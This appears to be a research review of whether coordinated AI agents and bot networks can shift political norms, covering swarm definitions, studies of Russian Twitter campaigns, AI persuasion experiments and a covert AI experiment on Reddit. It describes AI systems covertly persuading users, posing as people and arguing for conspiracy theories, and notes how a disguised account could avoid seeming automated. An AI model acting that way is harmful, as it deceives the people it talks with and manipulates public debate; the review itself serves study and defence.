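# Coordinated AI agents and the shifting of political norms: evidence, detection and countermeasures

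## Political norms, bot networks and AI swarms

An influence operation is an organised effort to change public opinion, debate or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. On social media, operators have mostly used fake accounts. One government office, company or party controls hundreds or thousands of them, and readers mistake them for separate people who happen to agree. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write what these accounts post. Developers also build the models into agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps and keep a record of what they have done. Agents can run the accounts as well as write for them. They can answer strangers, draw on earlier conversations and adjust to what the other accounts do. Much of the concern about agents involves false majorities, where accounts under one control make it look as if most people hold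 a view.

### What an operation can change

An influence operation may change people's private opinions, their beliefs about what others think, what they say or do in public, or which subjects they discuss. These can change independently, so a study that finds no change in private opinion does not rule out changes in the other three.

Beliefs about others matter because people use norms to guide their behaviour. *Social norms and social influence* (McDonald and Crandall, 2015) defines a social norm as an expectation about appropriate behaviour that occurs in a group. A political norm is a shared expectation about which political views and acts are common or acceptable. Psychologists following Robert Cialdini distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what people in a group do, from injunctive norms, which concern what they approve or disapprove of. For example, a resident of Pittsburgh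 may think that four in ten local voters share an openly anti-immigrant view, which is a belief about the descriptive norm. The same resident may think that the neighbours would look down on anyone who backed that view in public, which is a belief about the injunctive norm.

Both beliefs are perceived norms, and both may be wrong. According to *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, people attend to only a few sources of information about a norm, and what they perceive rarely matches how others around them behave. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) gives the example that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance: most members of a group privately reject a view but act on the mistaken belief that most others accept it.

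The Pittsburgh example comes from an experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues ran in 2018 with 1,600 people from the area. Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 presidential election, but Hillary Clinton had won the county, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that Trump had won locally and others that Clinton had. They then offered everyone a small cash bonus for authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. They promised half the participants anonymity and suggested to the other half that people from their area would be able to see who had donated.

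| | Told that Clinton won | Told that Trump won |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of local support for an anti-immigrant statement | 42.6% | 50.1% |
| Donated when anonymous | 30% | 31% |
| Donated when the decision seemed public | 20% | 33% |

Private willingness to donate did not change. Publicity cut donations by a third among people who heard that Clinton had won, but made no significant difference among those who heard that Trump had won. The stigma disappeared as the perceived descriptive norm rose by seven or eight points. The researchers asked participants to estimate the norm only after the donation, so some donors may have inflated their estimates. The information was also true and concerned an election, which is a more credible signal than a crowd of strangers online.

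The same team also asked 1,830 Democrats to split $2 with someone who had made the donation. When the donation was public, they gave more to a donor from an area where Trump had won than to one from an area where Clinton had won, presumably because the first might only have been going along with the neighbours. The area made no difference when the donation was anonymous. A change in the perceived norm can therefore reduce the punishment for expressing a view, as well as embolden people who already hold it.

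Perceived norms also changed separately from private opinions after the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage in June 2015. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, followed 1,063 people over five survey waves. Perceived support for same-sex marriage rose after the ruling, but personal attitudes did not change. In a controlled experiment by the same researchers, however, both perceived norms and personal attitudes shifted among participants who read that a favourable ruling was likely.

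An operator can also target attention rather than opinions or norms. *Paths to Influence* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) treats the prominence of ideas as the common target of influence operations on social media. It defines an idea's prominence as its share of the combined strength of all the ideas competing in the discussion. An operator can therefore promote an idea by strengthening it or weakening its rivals, and can bury one by attacking it or strengthening its rivals. If 20 of 100 posts under a hashtag concern a massacre, another 100 unrelated posts cut that share from 20% to 10% without arguing against anything. Before the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, accounts linked to the Chinese state published tens of thousands of posts under #GenocideGames, a hashtag that activists had been using to discuss the treatment of the Uyghurs. Many of the posts were unrelated to that subject.

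### Bot networks and coordinated inauthentic behaviour

A bot network is a set of fake accounts under one control, run wholly or partly by software. In the simplest kind, the accounts post or repost the same text on a schedule, and the volume pushes a topic up the platform's rankings. Troll farms use paid staff instead. The best known, Russia's Internet Research Agency, targeted the 2016 US election with personas, invented identities that each had their own history and style. Operators with links to China have often relied on large numbers of accounts. When Daryl Morey, then general manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team, tweeted in support of Hong Kong in October 2019, thousands of accounts flooded the replies with attacks, and Morey apologised.

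Linvill and Warren explain such differences partly by cost. Cheap, simple bots are enough to dilute a conversation, but an operator who badly wants one idea to succeed has reason to pay for carefully made content and believable personas. Language models change this trade-off by making believable personas cheaper.

Platforms needed a rule that would cover all of this without catching ordinary campaigning. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) describes the target as sets of accounts and pages that work together to deceive people about who they are and what they are doing. The current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy of Meta, Facebook's parent company, defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, in which fake accounts are central. The term generally means accounts that work together while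 misleading others about who they are or who controls them.

Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour depends mainly on the use of fake accounts. Coordination alone is not a sufficient test, because parties routinely ask their supporters to post together. Content is not sufficient either. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* recounts that the company has seen operators reuse real people's posts and real people share operators' memes without knowing where they came from. However, the definition is narrow enough that a deceptive campaign can avoid it by using real people. Meta announced in December 2022 that it had disrupted more than 200 such networks since 2017. Two-thirds of them had targeted audiences in their own countries, Peterson reported in *Russia focused on US, Ukraine, Africa with coordinated tactics* (2022).

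### What makes a set of agents a swarm

Writing in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, defined a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

1. The agents keep lasting identities and memory, so that an account can pick up last month's conversation.
2. They coordinate towards shared objectives but vary their tone and content.
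3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to the way people respond.
4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can work across several platforms.

A scripted network influences people by repeating messages, while a swarm could do so through accounts that differ from one another, reply in context and drop whatever is not working. This describes a capability, and the article's warnings about democracy are conditional. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues tie them to platforms that reward coordinated messaging and put engagement ahead of authenticity.

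*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026), a study of the risks in Africa, tightens the definition in the *Science* article. The *Science* article's first and last authors wrote it with a different group of co-authors. It uses five criteria: multiplicity (several agents or personas), coordination, persistence, adaptation and what it calls collective agency, meaning that the system can share out tasks, pass on information and revise its tactics with less continuous human direction than older operations needed. Working across platforms is no longer part of the definition. All five criteria are matters of degree, and neither a huge volume of AI-written text nor a large number of accounts is enough to make a swarm.

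The study also describes a scale of four levels. To illustrate them, suppose a governing party wants the postponement of an election to look popular.

- **AI-assisted content production.** A staff member asks a model for fifty versions of a message, picks the best and posts them.
- **Coordinated synthetic personas.** The party runs fifty accounts, each with a name, a home town and a way of writing. Staff still decide what the accounts will push and when.
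- **Adaptive multi-agent campaigning.** Agents run the accounts. They register which posts draw replies, change the message or the audience, and divide the work among themselves, while staff look in from time to time.
- **Goal-revising swarms.** The agents also change their intermediate aims. They might give up on the postponement for a while and cast doubt on the electoral commission first.

Under the study's definition, an adaptive campaign counts as a swarm, but a set of centrally managed personas does not. An operator who runs a thousand convincing AI-written personas on a fixed plan still has a bot network. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues regard swarms that revise their goals as speculative. They found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, in which people supply local knowledge, credibility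 and access to accounts while models supply volume, translation and variation.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who find a network usually cannot tell how it affected people's opinions, but they can see where its posts spread. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) uses that spread to sort operations into six categories, which researchers can apply as soon as they identify an operation.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
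|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several social media platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream news coverage |
| Five | Amplification by high-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

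A "community" here need not be a real audience, so an operation whose posts circulate among its own accounts on three websites is in Category Two, as many are. In *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI examined five covert operations that had used its models, none of which scored above Category Two. Journalists and politicians also have a large effect on an operation's score, because it reaches Categories Four and Five only when people like them pick up its material.

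The Breakout Scale measures spread. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* distinguishes potential impact, which analysts infer from traces such as reach and engagement, from effective impact, which is a change in attitudes or offline actions. Except at the very top, the scale measures potential impact. It also best fits the operations Nimmo had in mind, which seek a wide audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points to a newer kind, reported by Anthropic in April 2025, in which personas try to build relationships and settle into a community. A persona that spent a year winning the trust of forty people in one local group would stay in Category One even if it changed what they believed about their neighbours.

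### From operator to norm

Fake accounts can shift a political norm only if several things happen in turn. An operator creates accounts that survive the platform's checks, the accounts coordinate, and real people see their posts. Those people revise their idea of what others think or approve of, and then change what they say or do in public. That change either outlasts the campaign or fades. An operator who only wants to bury a subject can skip the later steps.

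Any of these links can fail. A platform may delete the accounts in their first week, the accounts may act so much alike that they are detected, or their posts may reach hardly anyone outside the network. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin add in *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) that a person may see a message without processing it, process it without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. They would count an operation as influence only if people behaved differently from how they would have behaved without it. That is the right test for the last link but too strict for the middle ones, because it would not register the rise in perceived support after the same-sex marriage ruling until somebody acted on it.

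Research has concentrated on the early steps by which AI agents might shift political norms. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that only nine of 86 papers on generative AI and influence operations claimed to measure impact. All nine reported one-off laboratory studies of questions such as whether people could tell AI-generated content from human work.

People may see signs of a new norm without coming to believe in it. Prentice and Paluck (2020), in *Engineering social change using social norms*, describe perceived norms as hypotheses that people keep testing against what they observe. Someone who reads online that the whole town has turned against the mayor can listen to colleagues at lunch. Simple messages about what others do have worked well for household energy use, where reports that compare a home's consumption with the neighbours' reduce it, even after the reports stop. Prentice and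 Paluck think these messages work because hardly anyone can observe how much electricity the people next door use. If they are right, a false majority should fade fastest where people talk politics face to face, and last longest on opinions that people keep to themselves or attribute to strangers in other parts of the country.

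## What past bot networks did to opinions and votes

Most of what researchers know about how fake accounts affect voters comes from one operation, the Internet Research Agency's campaign on Twitter around the 2016 US election. Twitter later released lists of the accounts it attributed to the agency, and two research teams matched those lists to people whose political views they had surveyed more than once. Neither team detected a change in opinions, and the team that also studied votes found no effect on them. Both studies concern accounts run largely by paid staff on Twitter in 2016 and 2017. What they imply for AI agents depends on why the campaign had so little effect.

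### The Internet Research Agency on Twitter

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 election. The polling firm YouGov interviewed them in three waves between April and the end of October, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers also collected the 1.2 billion posts that the accounts these users followed had made in the eight months before election day, and looked for those from the Russian accounts. They counted a post as an exposure if it would have appeared in a user's timeline, because they could not tell whether the user had read it.

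By that measure, the campaign reached 63% of users at least once, which scales up to about 32 million Americans. But 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. The sample's timelines contained roughly 680,000 Russian posts over eight months, so the most exposed 1%, about 15 people, averaged more than 30,000 each, while the least exposed 90% averaged about ten. Most of the posts reached people through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed.

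In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's timeline had four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. The Russian campaign therefore mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, the candidate it favoured.

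Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers before the campaign with their answers just before the election. They asked about ideology, eight issues such as a wall on the Mexican border, and how far apart people thought the two candidates stood. People with more exposure did not move towards Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart. The average estimates were 0.05 standard deviations for people's own positions and 0.06 for perceived polarisation. For all but one of 18 outcomes, the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If the changes in people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points on the 100-point scale, that limit would be five points.

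The researchers estimated how the sample would have voted with no Russian posts. The estimated effect of exposure on the vote for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. This is an average over all respondents, most of whom had little or no exposure, so it is not the effect on each exposed person. Two other measures, one of which also counted abstentions and third-party votes, gave −0.4 points.

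*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) used surveys from October and November 2017, originally conducted for a different experiment. The same 1,239 Republicans and Democrats, who all used Twitter at least three times a week, answered both surveys. Twitter gave the researchers the identifiers of 4,256 Internet Research Agency accounts, which they used to identify who had interacted with one between the surveys. An interaction could be a like, a retweet, a follow, or just a friend's tweet that mentioned the account. About 19% of the sample had interacted with an agency account at some point. After excluding people who had done so before the first survey, the researchers compared the 44 who interacted with one between the surveys with 1,106 others.

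They measured six outcomes:

- how warmly people rated the other party
- how unhappy they would be to have its supporters as relatives, friends or colleagues
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their answers to ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side

None of the six outcomes changed significantly. But one group had only 44 people, so a plain comparison of averages has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, and the study could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers therefore extended the period to February 2016 to April 2018, which gave them 213 people with at least one interaction and 67 with three or more. They had only one outcome for that whole period, a five-point ideology scale, and again found no significant effect.

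Another weakness of the comparison is that Twitter had deleted the retweets of agency posts, so Bail and colleagues could not count people who had seen the posts only because a friend had retweeted them. They judged that this was unlikely to matter, partly because mentions were far more common than retweets in their data. In the 2016 timelines, however, Eady and colleagues found that retweets accounted for 75–80% of exposures by election day. Some of the 1,106 people counted as unexposed had probably seen agency posts too, which would make any effect harder to find.

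### How far bots amplified unreliable news

Other researchers have measured whether bots help stories spread, but not what readers came to believe. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) collected 13.6 million tweets posted from May 2016 to March 2017. The tweets linked to articles from 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations had listed as unreliable. The researchers scored accounts with Botometer, a program that estimates how automated an account looks.

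In a random sample of accounts that had shared such articles, 6% scored as likely bots, but they posted 31% of the tweets. Among the most active spreaders, a third were likely bots. Bots were most common in the first few seconds after an article appeared on Twitter. They also tended to mention users with large followings. For example, one account tagged Donald Trump in 19 tweets that linked to the same false claim about millions of illegal votes. People retweeted likely bots almost as often as they retweeted other people.

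Shao and colleagues concluded that bots amplified the articles' reach among humans, because human sharing rose more than proportionally with bot sharing. Bots programmed to pick up stories that were already attracting attention would produce a similar pattern. The researchers also calculated that removing the small percentage of accounts most likely to be bots would virtually eliminate the links. This assumes that people who had retweeted a bot would not have found the story elsewhere. The numbers also depend on how often Botometer mistakes people for bots.

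In a rival analysis, also from 2018, Vosoughi and colleagues argued that bots do not entirely explain the success of false news. Shao and colleagues attributed the disagreement to method, saying that Vosoughi's team covered only stories that fact-checkers had examined and left out bots that reshared links first posted by humans.

Later studies found a more limited role for bots. In *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter*, the median daily bot score was 0.25 for tweets linking to unreliable sources and 0.22 for vaccine tweets in general, a small but statistically significant difference. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) examined chains of retweets and found that links between coordinated and ordinary accounts levelled off at about half of all links in a chain, however many coordinated accounts took part. This suggests that beyond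 some point, adding accounts does not bring proportionally more contact with real users.

*Five myths about influence operations* (2026), which covers 25 million tweets from seven state campaigns, found that the operations' own amplification supplied between 0.10% and 5.31% of the reach of their most successful content. The rest came from an audience the operators did not control. Bots may still matter early on, by pushing a story until real people take it up, but most of a successful post's reach depends on whether those people want to share it.

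### Studies that did find effects

The clearest evidence of an effect on voting concerns paid advertising. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, recruited about 13,500 Americans to run a tool that recorded the Facebook ads they received in the six weeks before the 2016 election. They identified 59,771 ads that discouraged voting or tried to split a party's support. Some called for an election boycott or gave false voting information, while others promoted third-party candidates or attacked the candidate of the reader's own side. None of the sponsors, which included the Internet Research Agency, had reported their campaigns to the federal authorities.

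The researchers then checked official turnout records. They weighted the people who had received no such ads to match the recipients on 35 characteristics, including past turnout. Turnout was 65.89% among recipients and 67.75% among the others, a gap of 1.86 percentage points. Among non-white voters in mostly non-white counties of battleground states, the gap was 17.3 points, though estimates for such small groups are imprecise.

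Kim and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed effects like this one because they inferred exposure from whom people followed and averaged over many kinds of message. Advertisers also choose who sees an ad, so users do not select themselves into the exposed group. However, advertisers may choose people who were already less likely to vote. The study passed a check for this using 2012 turnout, but the main gap was no longer statistically significant when the comparison group had received only other political ads, or no political ads at all. A bot network also cannot pay to appear in the feeds of a chosen group, as an advertiser can.

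Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, used Russian public holidays as a natural experiment, because they have no obvious connection with American politics. Tweets by the Russian accounts fell by 35% on those days, and the Democrats' odds in election betting markets peaked. The researchers regard this as consistent with successful interference on Trump's behalf. But only about 14 of the holidays they used fell within the two years of betting data before the election, so a few unusual days could strongly affect the result. Betting odds also measure what traders expect other people to do, which is closer to a perceived norm than to a vote.

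Research on more recent elections has not settled whether bots change opinions or votes. *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026) estimated that users who had seen pro-European posts were 22 percentage points more likely to express pro-European views later. The estimate for pro-Russian posts was 52 points, but it is based on 21 exposed users. The study covers exposure to political posts in general, not just those by bots. People also tend to follow accounts they already agree with, which makes it hard to tell how much the posts influenced them.

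In Romania, Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, won the first round of the 2024 presidential election with almost 23% of the vote, but the Constitutional Court annulled the result (DFRLab, *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate*, 2024). VSquare reported that TikTok removed a network of 27,217 fake accounts that had promoted Georgescu and the AUR party. The network had 70,800 followers, fewer than three per account. Follower counts are a poor measure of reach, because comments and purchased engagement can also affect what other users see. Neither the follower count nor the election result shows how many votes the accounts changed. DiResta still treated the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026).

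### What the null results leave open

The Twitter studies make a large effect on individual opinions unlikely, but they cannot rule out a small one that matters in a close election. Kim and colleagues give Trump's 2016 winning margins as 0.27 points in Michigan, 0.72 in Pennsylvania and 0.77 in Wisconsin. Eady and colleagues calculated an interval whose upper end is a 0.78-point gain for Trump among Twitter users. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so if they voted at the usual rate and nobody else was affected, that gain would be about 0.16 points of the whole vote. Each switch from Clinton to Trump changes the lead by two votes, so the effect on the lead would be 0.33 points. Spread evenly across the country, this would have been enough to decide Michigan but not the other two states, and Clinton needed more than Michigan to win. This is an upper limit, and the central estimate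 is a slight loss for Trump.

Neither study measured perceived norms, such as how many of their neighbours or fellow citizens respondents thought held a view, or whether they thought it was acceptable to express it. Eady and colleagues asked where the candidates stood, and Bail and colleagues asked how people felt about the other party. In the Pittsburgh donation experiment, information about local voting changed what people would do in public but not what they did in private. Neither Twitter study would have detected a campaign with that effect.

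A change in a norm would also be hard to detect by comparing exposed people with unexposed ones. Suppose troll accounts made a slur seem normal on Twitter, journalists reported that it had become common, and everyone's sense of what was acceptable shifted by the same amount. The difference between the two groups would stay at zero. CREST's *Disinformation*, an assessment by a British security research centre, makes the related point that direct exposure in the United States is so small that if these operations work, they must work in some other way.

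The studies could also have missed slow effects. Bail and colleagues' main comparison covered one month, and Eady and colleagues' study covered about seven. The agency had begun its English-language work around 2014, so Eady and colleagues' first survey, in April 2016, would already have included any earlier change in opinion.

Both samples also leave out most of the people whom influence operations target. They cover American Twitter users, and Bail and colleagues surveyed only partisans, who may be harder to persuade than people with weak political ties. Neither study covers the 126 million Facebook users who, by the company's estimate, could have seen Russian content. CREST notes that operations in conflict settings remain almost completely unstudied. Eady and colleagues add that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, which could damage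 trust in elections even if no post changed a vote.

### Reach times effect

A simple calculation shows why an operation can reach many people and still change very little. Suppose 5 million people vote in an election between candidates A and B, and an operation for B reaches 4% of them, or 200,000 voters. Those voters become, on average, 0.5 percentage points more likely to vote for B instead of A. This is slightly below the 0.7 points that Eady and colleagues cite from research on campaign advertising, an estimate that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

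If a bot network reaches 4% of an electorate of 5,000,000 and persuades 0.5% of those voters to switch from A to B, B gains 1,000 votes from A (5,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.005). B's share of the vote rises by 0.02 percentage points, and B's lead over A rises by 0.04 points because A loses the votes that B gains.

| Share of voters reached | Effect per person reached | Votes switched | Change in B's share | Change in B's lead |
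|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.5 points | 1,000 | 0.02 points | 0.04 points |
| 40% | 0.5 points | 10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 4% | 5 points | 10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 40% | 5 points | 100,000 | 2 points | 4 points |

A tenfold rise in the number of people reached would shift as many votes as a tenfold rise in the effect on each person. Either one alone would decide only a very close election, but both together would decide many ordinary ones.

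The two numbers depend on each other. If four in five of the people reached already support B, only the remaining 40,000 can switch, and the first row falls from 1,000 votes to 200. Something like this happened in 2016, when the Russian posts went mostly to strong Republicans. Reach figures may also be too high. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence* notes that it is unclear how far platforms' counts of views and engagement include bots. However, the calculation leaves out people who pass the message on, and counting them would raise the total.

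Kim and colleagues write that their 1.86-point effect amounts to about 4.7 million fewer votes nationally. But 4.7 million is about 1.9% of American adults, so the figure would be right only if every adult had received the ads. If a quarter had received them, the loss would be closer to 1.2 million.

### Why the campaigns achieved so little

One explanation is that changing political opinions is hard for everyone. Bail and colleagues cite a review of 49 field experiments in which the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate was zero. Those campaigns were run by professionals who knew the country and had no need to hide. The Internet Research Agency also faced an audience that mostly agreed with it already, and competed with about 140 posts a day from news media and politicians. If these were the obstacles, cheaper labour would not remove them, because an operator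 with a million AI agents would still be competing for the same attention and reaching mostly people who already agreed.

The other explanation is that the campaigns lacked the staff for methods that might have worked, such as talking with people individually. According to Almond and colleagues, the agency had more than eighty employees on its American project in July 2016, working in 12-hour shifts. Its posts reached 32 million Americans, or about 400,000 for each employee. *Five myths about influence operations* describes the seven state campaigns it covers as "thinly staffed production desks" whose behaviour was scripted and rarely seemed to respond to feedback. AI agents could answer each person, remember the exchange and work through holidays.

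The agency's record partly supports both explanations. Just 1% of its accounts produced 89% of the posts that reached people's timelines. Some of its most carefully developed personas had tens or even hundreds of thousands of followers, as Linvill and Warren note, so skilled work did increase reach. If AI models can do that work cheaply, an operator could run thousands of such accounts where the agency managed a few dozen. But Linvill and Warren's economic model assumes that each further unit of effort adds less influence than the one before. Thousands of personas would compete for the same readers.

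How hard it is to persuade people also depends on the source. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026, *Foreign influencer operations*) showed Americans videos in a copy of the TikTok app. Videos from pro-China influencers made viewers more favourable to China, while videos from Chinese state media made them less favourable.

The Twitter studies are good evidence that scattered posts in the feeds of committed partisans change few minds. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of long personal exchanges with a fake account, because hardly any participants had such an exchange. More than a third of the 2016 sample had no Russian posts in their timelines, and most of the others had only a small number over eight months.

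## How people respond to AI arguments and to false majorities

The Russian accounts on Twitter rarely held long conversations. Researchers have since put thousands of people into conversations with AI models that try to change their minds. In most of these experiments, a single model argues for a view. In a few, several agents state the same view, so participants face an apparent majority as well as an argument. Like an argument, an apparent majority can change what people believe about an issue, but it can also change what they think everybody else believes.

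### One conversation with a persuasive model

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The partner was either a person or a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A comparison group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

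| Persuader | Rise in agreement, compared with the non-political chat |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI average. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group.

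In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had been raising money for the charity for seven years.

Other experiments also found that models are persuasive, though the size of the effect varies with the subject. Conversations of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

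Models can also argue for false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Participants knew they were talking to AI. The models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, although later corrections reversed the rise. When participants wrote mock social media posts, conversations against the theory had a large effect on what they wrote, but conversations in favour of it had little. This is another case in which private belief changed without a similar change in public expression.

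### What a disguised account gives up

Much of AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from writing longer replies faster. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

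Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants whose partner had made many false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied.

An account posing as an ordinary person would look automated if it answered every comment with 300 words in a second. Participants rated the slowed-down AI as more human-like. Such an account would therefore lose about four of the 13 points, but it would still argue as well as a coached debater, and an operator could run thousands of these accounts at once.

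An AI account that poses as a person may also lose a second advantage, which is that people argue less with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more as a result. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI could not change its position, so there was little point in trying to convince it. Tomaino's example is whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so people may react differently on politics. For single messages, the label seems not to matter. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,500 Americans, in which messages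 about public policy moved opinion by almost ten points whether the label named an AI or a human expert. People cannot argue back and forth with a written message, which may explain why the two results differ.

Personal tailoring has so far added little to the persuasiveness of AI messages, though people often expect it to make AI agents especially dangerous. Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor discussing it interactively was much more persuasive than one generic message. An agent that remembers earlier conversations may gain a person's trust in ways that a single session cannot reveal, but fitting arguments to the person has not yet been shown to give it an advantage.

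### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an AI that had to wait for a suitable conversation. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

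| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The hidden arguments rarely came up. Basic income appeared in about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page. They had chosen basic income because it offered many openings. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.04% for abortion.

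The rarity of the hidden arguments does not fully explain their small effect. For people who received at least one hidden argument because of the experiment, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were also brief. Sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

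Timing probably accounts for some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while many of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving a hidden argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This comparison is less reliable because those people differed from the rest in what they chose to talk about.

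The group with the hidden arguments also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but did not send significantly fewer messages.

Unlike a chatbot, a fake account on social media can join a political discussion without waiting for a user to raise the subject. But the people in that discussion are likely to be politically engaged, and Velez and colleagues expect such people to be the hardest to persuade. The account also has to hold their attention, whereas the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were paid for their time. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is still no evidence of large-scale AI persuasion outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology.

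### The undisclosed test on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 disguised AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the researchers' draft paper described the AI comments as three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

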